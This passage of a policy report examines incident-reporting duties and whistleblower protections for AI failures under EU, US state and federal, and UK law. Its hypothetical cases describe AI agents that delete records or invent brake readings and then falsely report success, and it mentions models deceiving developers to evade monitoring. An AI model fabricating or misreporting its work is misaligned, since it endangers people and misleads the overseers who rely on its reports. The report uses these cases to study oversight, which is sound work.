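The duty to report rests mainly on the system's "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. If a company buys a claims agent, the provider would be the software vendor, not the company that built the underlying model. A retailer that commissioned its own agent and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

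Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the system's provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest it may do so depends on the harm:

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
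| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These periods start when the system's provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately.

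Some industries have narrower duties. Under Article 73, a bank that built its own credit-scoring system might have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority. If they cannot reach the provider, they take over its duties under Article 73. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must report this and stop using it.

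Deployers must also keep, for at least six months, any logs under their control that the system generates automatically. These logs could help an investigator more than the incident report. The insurer's wrong closures went on for five months, so six months of logs would cover all of them if somebody noticed the problem promptly. But the Act requires a record of events, not necessarily a full transcript, so a log might show that the agent closed a claim but not that it never opened the invoice.

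The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. This is difficult when a report is due only after serious harm. A hundred small failures with the same cause would be a better early warning than one death, but the Act does not require anyone to report them.

### The delay to the European rules

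The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems for employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone ones.

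Article 26 is one of the postponed rules. An online edition of the Act still lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but that duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little effect before the other rules apply. In practice, the AI Act does not, as of late 2026, require an ordinary company in the EU to report a failure of its AI system.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. It also gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer built the underlying model. Ordinary deployers stay under national supervision, so a fault that affects retailers in ten countries could still be reported to ten different authorities.

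Companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must already report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also monitor media reports and incident databases, and give downstream developers and users a clear channel for reporting incidents. A retailer that uses one of these models could report through that channel, but the code does not require it to.

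### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. California counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company of any size that only uses such a model is not its developer.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that count:

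- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

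The law uses "catastrophic risk" only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The last item, on deception by a model, is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is harmed. However, it applies only when the model deceives its developer, not a customer.

New York's law adopts California's definition. An earlier version covered only critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report.

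The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers describes it as similar. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that the state will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor might examine how a developer handles reports from its customers, but would have no reason to inspect how a retailer uses AI in its own operations.

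### One failure under each law

Suppose the imaginary retailer sells clothes online in the EU and the United States. It buys an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts. The agent deletes 40,000 accounts that were not duplicates, along with their order histories and gift-card balances, then reports that it has merged everything correctly. The retailer finds out three weeks later, when customers complain that they cannot log in.

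| Law | Who has reporting duties | Who must report the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider and its deployer, from December 2027 at the earliest | Nobody, because merging customer accounts is not a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Suppliers of models with systemic risk | Probably nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Nobody |
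| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Almost certainly nobody |

The second row is the least certain. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a lawyer could argue that losing 40,000 people's records breached obligations meant to protect that right. But the company that built the model would first need to learn of the loss, and the AI Act does not require the retailer to tell it.

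The retailer probably does have a duty to report under a law that isn't about AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach. A company must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A complete backup might remove that risk, though the company would still have to record the breach internally. US state data breach laws mostly cover people obtaining data without permission, so they usually wouldn't apply to a deletion.

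A GDPR notice would describe lost data and might not mention that an AI agent caused the loss or lied about it. The authority could conclude that the retailer needs better backups, and the vendor's other customers would not learn about the agent's failure.

The result would be different if the agent screened job applications for the retailer, deleted 400 of them unread and reported that it had assessed them all. Screening job applications would be a high-risk use from December 2027. If the deletion breached the applicants' fundamental rights, the retailer would have to tell the vendor and the national authority immediately, and the vendor would have to file a report within 15 days. The agent's misbehaviour is the same in both cases, so anyone studying it through these reports would see only a small and rather arbitrary part of it.

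### Other countries

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, for rules on reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and South Africa, had none.

Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs an authority to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts.

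Only six provisions set a consequence for failing to report. Three, all under EU law, carry fines, two Brazilian provisions carry corrective orders, and one Indian provision carries the loss of a legal protection. Nineteen others state no consequence. The remaining two, both Indian, are lenient by design, and one of them is the central bank committee's proposal.

None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice mentions them, but lets the model's supplier decide whether they are important enough to report. Outside the EU, the only binding duty in force on private companies requires online intermediaries in India to report certain illegal material. India and Israel also have rules for companies that merely use AI, but only as guidance. Few lawmakers have therefore tried what Dixon and Frase propose, and there is not yet evidence from any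 country in the survey of how a general duty on deployers works.

### Vague thresholds

Critics of mandatory reporting can fairly object that nobody knows how bad harm must be to count as "serious". The loss of 40,000 customer accounts might be serious harm to property or just a nuisance. The company judges first, and it has good reasons to call the loss a nuisance.

Wei and Heim describe how companies can use unclear rules to avoid reporting. When US requirements did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. Precise rules can leave loopholes too. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption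 key.

A law could reduce the uncertainty by listing reportable events, setting numerical limits or defining which AI behaviour must be reported. Wei and Heim think it is unclear which approach suits AI. For private deployments, triggers based on the system's behaviour look promising, because it is easier to establish that an agent deleted records without permission, or reported work it had not done, than to decide how serious the harm was. Such a trigger would cover the retailer's case even if a backup had prevented any loss.

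Behavioural triggers would miss some failures. An agent that misreads a policy and closes valid claims might follow its instructions as it understands them and report its work truthfully. The law would still need a threshold based on harm to cover such cases.

### Small firms and trivial reports

Broad duties cost more. Sidhu and colleagues note that they burden both the companies and the authority, particularly if people have to read every report. If 200,000 companies each sent in four reports a year and an official spent 15 minutes on each report, the authority would need about 120 full-time readers. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their voluntary hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They compare this with funding of $73.9 million in the 2024 fiscal year for a compulsory US programme on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

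Small companies would find a reporting duty hardest to meet, because few have compliance staff. In 2026 the EU softened the AI Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI, partly because of the burden on smaller firms. Overlapping reporting rules add to the burden. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 US federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies.

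Several proposals would reduce the burden of reporting. Robusto wants forms that require as little as possible but let people say as much as they like. Letting companies send a short first notice and the details later, as Article 73 already does, would help those still dealing with the failure. A single contact point could spare companies from working out which authority is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of events as different as pollution and rail accidents and passes each one to the right agency.

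Leaving out minor failures altogether would be a mistake. Sidhu and colleagues mention the argument that some harms look insignificant one at a time but are severe in total, and the insurer's wrong closures are a good example. Companies could report such failures as totals. A tiered duty might look like this, with purely illustrative limits:

| Event | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or permanent loss affecting more than 10,000 people | A short notice within three days and a full account later |
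| Lesser harm, or an agent that reports work it has not done | The number of cases and the number of tasks the agent handled, once a quarter |
| A near miss that a routine check catches | Nothing, but the company keeps a record for inspectors |

The retailer would have to send a notice within three days. The insurer would report in its quarterly return the 90 wrong closures it had recorded and the 8,000 claims its agent had handled. If every company used the same definitions, software could add up such figures from thousands of companies and detect an unusual rise. The returns would also show total use, which public incident databases lack.

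Lawmakers could exempt the smallest companies from the quarterly return without losing much information. Many of them use the same agents as larger companies, whose reports might reveal a shared fault. The exemption would be riskier for agents sold mainly to small firms, such as bookkeeping tools. The vendors of those agents could report for all their customers, if they received enough data from them.

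### The incentive not to look

A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Deadlines under the AI Act start only when someone becomes aware of the incident, and the retailer's agent had reported success. Managers can truthfully say they didn't know about a failure if they never check for one, and checking carefully creates work for the legal department. Companies might also write less down, as some already do after cyberattacks.

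Confidentiality is the usual answer to the worry that reports will be used against those who file them. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That might reassure a company about its regulator, but it wouldn't stop customers from using the facts against it in court.

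Even complete confidentiality would not give the insurer a reason to look for wrongly closed claims that save it money. A reporting duty would therefore work much better if companies also had a duty to check their AI systems' decisions. Article 26 of the EU AI Act already requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep logs, but it doesn't require them to re-examine a set share of the systems' decisions.

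A duty to check need not take much work. Suppose the insurer had to re-examine a random 2% of the 8,000 claims its agent handled. At half an hour each, the 160 files would take one person about two weeks. About 20 of them would be wrong closures, and the insurer could use that count to estimate that the total was probably between 600 and 1,400. It could report that estimate instead of the 90 cases it happened to record. The authority would need to choose the files itself, or at least recheck a few, because an insurer that picked its own sample could pick the easy ones.

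## The view that employees are the most reliable source

Employees come across AI failures in their ordinary work, without anyone ordering an audit, and they can tell outsiders about them even when their managers would rather keep them quiet. An insurer that chooses which files its regulator sees can leave out the bad ones, but the employee who selects the files will have seen them. Employees can also describe things that nobody wrote down, such as a request to stop mentioning a problem in emails.

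Many employees who know about a problem say nothing outside the company, often because they fear for their jobs. A law can reduce that fear by protecting them from retaliation, or offset it by offering them a share of the eventual fine. If this persuades even one person to speak, a regulator can learn about a failure that the company would never have reported.

### A planner finds false brake checks

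At a hypothetical logistics firm, 400 lorries are each due a brake check every week. Mechanics take the readings, and an AI agent turns them into inspection records. When readings are missing, the agent sometimes invents them and marks the lorry as safe. A maintenance planner notices because one record puts a lorry in the workshop on a day its satellite tracker shows it 300 kilometres away. The planner looks for similar mismatches and finds 11 more.

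The planner's manager promises to raise the matter with the vendor and asks the planner not to put anything in writing. A month later the agent is still inventing readings.

The planner could now go to the firm's compliance department, a transport or workplace safety regulator, the police or a journalist. Telling the agent's vendor might be the quickest way to warn other customers, but whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to employers and authorities, not to vendors.

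*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) gives an idea of what the planner is risking. It examines lawsuits that whistleblowers filed in the United States against companies accused of defrauding the government. In more than a third of cases, employees said the company had fired them. Others reported harassment (about 16%), threats (10%) or demotion (6%), and only 21% reported no retaliation. Companies mostly ignored the original complaint, opening an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. These are the employees' own accounts, and people whose employers listened to them had less reason to sue, so the figures probably overstate the risk for the average employee who raises a concern.

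### Protection that reaches any employer

The EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in specific areas. It applies whatever the employer's business is. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch explain that it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as current employees. They can report inside the organisation, to a national authority or, in some circumstances, to the public.

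Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, according to the European criminal law journal eucrim. This does little for the planner, because an agent that fills in one firm's brake records is probably not a high-risk system, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But the directive already covered transport safety, so the planner would be more clearly protected when reporting unsafe lorries than when reporting a dishonest AI agent. The authority might then receive a complaint about brakes that contains little about AI.

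British law is broader in that the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker at any employer report a danger to somebody's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The worker must reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The planner could go to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. If the firm dismissed the planner for reporting the danger, an employment tribunal could award uncapped compensation.

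The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Each federal law generally protects reports of a specific kind of wrongdoing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The planner's industry has such a law, the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, which protects drivers, mechanics and others whose work directly affects the safety of commercial vehicles. It would not apply if the same agent had falsified stock counts in the firm's warehouse.

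State laws fill some of the gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in all industries, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. New York also protects people who report a danger to public health or safety.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would add federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, and it covers the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, so the logistics firm's employees and independent contractors would qualify. Its supporters, however, talk mostly about AI developers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it the first federal bill built for people inside frontier AI companies.

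The planner could report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The planner could report it to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the firm, but the bill does not mention journalists. If the firm then fired the planner and the planner won the case, the firm would have to offer the job back, pay twice the lost wages with interest and cover the legal costs. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so it might not cover an AI assistant that came with the firm's office software.

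Senators introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

Another bill, which three members of Congress introduced on 9 October, would help staff in companies that sell to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and antitrust law across much of the economy but has no comprehensive whistleblower programme. The bill would protect people who report violations to the FTC and give them incentives to do so, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office. An employee of the retailer whose agent wiped out customers' gift-card balances might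 have a case to bring to the FTC, but false brake records fit consumer law less well.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays whistleblowers for information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The tip can be about a company in any industry, but it has to concern a violation of securities law. The planner might qualify if the firm were publicly traded and had told investors that it checked every lorry.

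### Protection for the staff of AI developers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and it protects only those developers' employees from retaliation. All of them can report violations of SB 53, but only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. LawAI points out that because the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. It also notes that the law doesn't cover contractors, and that the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

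An earlier draft of the law covered more people, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Neither version would have protected the planner, whose employer does not develop AI.

The EU's AI Office runs an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously, upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems the Office supervises. The Office mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other AI systems go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens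 three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

It is less clear whether a deployer's staff can use the tool. Another page, the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, mentions people connected to "providers or deployers". Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the tool covers deployers only if the Office directly supervises their systems. The planner might therefore be eligible if the logistics firm bought its agent from the company that built the model, but would probably have to go to a national authority if the firm bought it from a vendor that rents someone else's model.

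| Law or tool | Whose staff can use it | What they can report | Would it help the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | Any employer's | Breaches of EU law in certain areas, now including the AI Act | Probably, under transport safety rules |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Any employer's | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety | Yes |
| California's general law | Any employer's, except contractors | Violations of the law | Yes, if the false records break a law |
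| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Any employer's, including contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers that the employer has not properly addressed | Probably |
| US securities programme | Any employer's | Violations of securities law | Only if the firm misled investors |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' | Violations of SB 53 and, for some staff, catastrophic risks | No |
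| EU AI Office's tool | Certain AI providers' and perhaps some deployers' | Breaches of the AI Act | Probably not |

### Who exposed corporate fraud

The best evidence on whether employees are a reliable source comes from research on accounting and other corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, filtering out weak suits, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first set the exposure in motion. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron to a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for warning the company's chairman.

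In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's leadership exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees still missed, or kept quiet about, about five in six of these frauds. The sample doesn't include frauds that nobody exposed.

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of US health care, so these rewards are more often available in that industry. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 17 health care cases, and employees exposed seven of them. The difference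 is statistically significant, but health care could differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards.

Protecting employees without rewarding them worked less well. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees who report corporate fraud new protection against retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect, although their sample ended only two years later. Of the employees they could name, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In a summary under the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) recommend extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Later that year, Congress created the SEC's programme, which rewards employees who report securities violations.

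Dey and colleagues tested the effect of rewards more directly, using over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three US appeals court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive. Each was binding only in part of the country, so the researchers could compare courts that had to follow a decision with courts that didn't. After a decision, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits, and the share that ended in a settlement also rose. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly frivolous. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first, although critics of rewards had feared they would be.

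An increase of 6.9% is much smaller than the gap between 14% and 41%. But the courts only made an existing reward more generous, and introducing a reward could easily have a bigger effect. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward, so on this evidence it would help people who were going to speak anyway and might persuade fairly few others.

Whistleblowing may also do less harm to whistleblowers than people commonly believe. *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012), by the advocacy group TAF, cites a survey of 22 successful whistleblowers in which six reported divorces or severe family strain. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of them would have had such trouble anyway. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. They found no meaningful difference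 in divorces, but whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or $6,500, lower even ten years later. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for about 21 years.

The planner would probably bear the loss without the reward, unless the firm carries goods for the US government under a contract that requires weekly brake checks. The False Claims Act applies when a company knows that its claim for payment is false, or recklessly ignores the possibility. Before the planner's warning, the firm could say that the agent had misled it, but that excuse is much weaker for invoices it sent afterwards. If the government recovered $4 million, the planner could receive between $600,000 and $1.2 million.

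### Failures that break no law

Fraud is illegal by definition, but an AI agent can do a lot of harm without anyone breaking a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers only violations of federal law and dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The planner's case fits fairly easily because brakes are a matter of public safety. The imaginary insurer's wrongly closed claims are harder to fit. A claims handler who notices them might want to tell the state insurance supervisor, since states do most of the regulating of insurance in the US. But a few hundred unpaid plumbing claims are probably neither a violation of federal law nor a danger of the kind the Act covers, so the handler would have to rely on whatever protection the state provides.

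Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover AI-related violations of state law. Even that change might not help the handler, because the rules on paying claims promptly and fairly apply whether or not an AI agent makes the decision.

For physical dangers, a good answer to the problem is a law that protects anyone who reports a danger in good faith, whether or not it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that US law has for decades protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen first. An employee who makes an honest mistake can still keep this protection. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill requires only a reasonable belief.

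However, the bill also requires that the employer failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, a condition federal employees don't face. Gitau and colleagues recommend removing these words because they would give employers a ready-made defence. The logistics firm could produce one email asking the vendor for a fix and argue that it had responded. The planner would then have to show both that the lorries were dangerous and that the email wasn't enough.

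Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet, even some agreements that a court would refuse to enforce. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. A logistics planner at an ordinary company is unlikely to own valuable shares or attract such coverage, but probably has a contract that forbids sharing business records.

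Under British law, a contract term cannot prevent a protected report, and the American bill would not let employers use contracts to remove its protections. Gitau and colleagues would also forbid employers to discourage reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to the SEC. This seems worthwhile, because few employees will hire a lawyer to find out whether the agreement they signed is valid. Even with such a rule, the planner might not know whether it is safe to copy the brake records, which a regulator would want to see.

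### Fewer people left to notice

Dyck and colleagues explain the role of employees partly by how easily they get information. Short sellers, lawyers and securities regulators have to search for signs of fraud, while employees pick up a lot of relevant information in their normal work. AI agents weaken this advantage. The logistics firm bought its agent so that staff would no longer have to write or read inspection records, and people who don't read the records will not notice that some are false.

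A problem is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. If ten people know and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If better protection doubled each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance would rise to about 65%. If only the planner knows, the same improvement raises the chance of a report from 5% to 10%. A large accounting fraud usually needs help from several people, but an AI agent can invent brake readings for months without any human accomplice.

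The people who remain may each hold only part of the evidence. A driver may feel soft brakes but never see the record. The planner sees the record but may not see the transcript, which would show whether the agent invented the readings or copied them from a faulty sensor. The vendor's engineers may have the transcript but know nothing about the lorry. Even experts who have all the evidence overlook things. OpenAI's monitor, for instance, flagged coding-agent misbehaviour that none of the company's staff had reported.

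Regulators and companies could fairly cheaply help staff notice AI failures by telling them what to look for. A page of examples, such as an AI agent reporting that it made a check it could not have made, might help a driver or planner recognise a failure they would otherwise attribute to a computer glitch.

### What a regulator can do with one tip

The planner's 12 false records prove that the agent invents readings, but they don't show how often. The planner found them by looking for lorries that were somewhere else at the time. If the agent also invented readings for lorries in the yard, this method would miss them. The planner also can't tell whether the vendor's other customers have the same problem.

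A regulator with the power to demand records could estimate how many of the agent's records are false. The agent produces about 1,600 records every four weeks. If an inspector picked 200 of them at random, compared them with the mechanics' original readings and found 20 false ones, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 14%. But without the tip, the inspector would have had no particular reason to visit this firm or to doubt its unusually tidy paperwork.

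Fraud enforcement in US health care has come to depend on such tips. Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases* reports a study finding that, by 2005, whistleblowers started 90% of new fraud enforcement actions in the industry. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused. Their evidence was useful because the Justice Department had the staff and legal powers to follow it up. A tip about an AI agent may reach an office that has neither the staff nor the powers to investigate. LawAI warns that California's Attorney General, who can receive reports of catastrophic risk under SB 53, has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

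Whistleblowing also requires the planner to accuse an employer, and perhaps to get colleagues into trouble. The mechanics who forgot to enter their readings could be disciplined, although the agent would have hidden the gap from them too. Some people who would never accuse their employer might still describe what went wrong if they could do so without blaming anyone, as pilots can through confidential reporting schemes.

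## The view that reporting should be voluntary and free of blame

People describe their mistakes more openly when they don't expect punishment, and supporters of voluntary reporting think the same is true of companies. In their view, a company that fears a fine or a lawsuit will report as little as the law allows and may stop keeping written records of what went wrong.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the letters that patients take home. One letter leaves out a blood thinner, and the system falsely notes that it checked the medicine list against the pharmacy's records. A pharmacist spots the omission before the patient leaves. Most reporting duties would not apply because nobody was harmed, but every other hospital with the same system would want to know about the failure.

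If the law required a report, the hospital could truthfully write that a list of medicines was incomplete and that staff corrected it. The pharmacist might have added that the hospital stopped double-checking letters in March to save time. A law could hardly compel that detail, because no official would know to ask for it.

### Why a fine may not be enough

In a hypothetical case, a report would raise the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by one percentage point, an expected cost of $20,000. In return, the hospital would receive warnings from other hospitals worth $5,000. Reporting would cost it $15,000 on balance, so it stays quiet.

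If lawmakers fined hospitals for not reporting near misses, and the authority had only a 1% chance of discovering an unreported one, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million to outweigh the $15,000. Few legislatures would impose that for a letter that hurt nobody. If a confidential scheme cut the added risk of a lawsuit to 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would fall to $2,000, and the hospital would gain from reporting even without the threat of a fine.

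The argument for voluntary, blame-free reporting is strong for near misses and small failures inside companies, because outsiders have little chance of discovering them. It is much weaker for a failure that could ruin the company.

### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

McGregor hoped for a shared pool of incident data, but it has not appeared. He thinks this is largely because companies fear lawsuits, and he sees the risk of lawsuits growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

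McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements. At the hospital, the pharmacist would tell the lawyer about the missing blood thinner. Without mentioning the patient or the mistake, the lawyer would then tell the engineers that the system must check every list against the pharmacy's records and hold back any letter that doesn't match.

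This could well make the letters safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it alone. It also relies on lawyers, who sometimes told investigators of cyberattacks not to recommend better defences, according to interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues. McGregor would instead require lawyers to produce a fix. But a cautious lawyer might still keep the requirement vague, because a precise one dated the day after the omission would also interest a plaintiff. McGregor calls this a problem of institutional design and is working on it with the non-profit Arcadia Impact.

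Companies might be more willing to share the requirements than the incidents behind them. A list of requirements from fifty hospitals would give researchers a good idea of what goes wrong, though not how often.

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents. Governments have long coordinated security data, for example through CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps everyone. Collecting evidence that powerful companies' products cause harm is much harder politically. He points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to distribute data on product hazards is still contested. Once a government has experience with security incidents, it could collect data on other failures too.

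Lawmakers elsewhere also seem to find voluntary measures easier to adopt than binding ones. Only 22% of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law.

### Thierer's objection to sweeping requirements

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more generally to mandatory reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warns that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and could produce information that isn't very useful. He also thinks reports could expose companies to litigation, which would make the policy hard to enact. He would concentrate on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

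Thierer is probably right that a broad duty to report would produce many useless forms. But his narrower approach would leave out the missing blood thinner and most other back-office failures, so it works better as a limit on compulsory reporting than as a way to learn about ordinary companies.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, disagrees about litigation. She argues that taking part in a reporting system and acting on its lessons is evidence that a company acted reasonably, which it has to show in court. That would help a hospital that fixed its letters promptly, but one that ignored a warning for six months would be worse off than if it had never joined.

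Jeanmarie would make reporting compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and some other serious events, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. McGregor offers careful companies another reason to support government data. He told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm the least responsible one causes. But a company could prove it was safer only if its rivals reported too, which a voluntary scheme cannot ensure.

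### The US approach starts with attacks

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies on methods that governments already use for cyberattacks. It calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans in the public and private sectors. The standards institute NIST would work with industry on the guidance, according to CyberScoop, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would revise its own guidance. CISA (2025) had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents, which describes the protections for those who share and what the agency does with their reports.

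The Action Plan also calls for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). ISACs are groups through which companies exchange warnings about attacks, usually within one industry. The AI centre would be the first for a particular technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a CISA official said in early 2026 that the centre had no timeline and that agencies were still circulating a draft memo.

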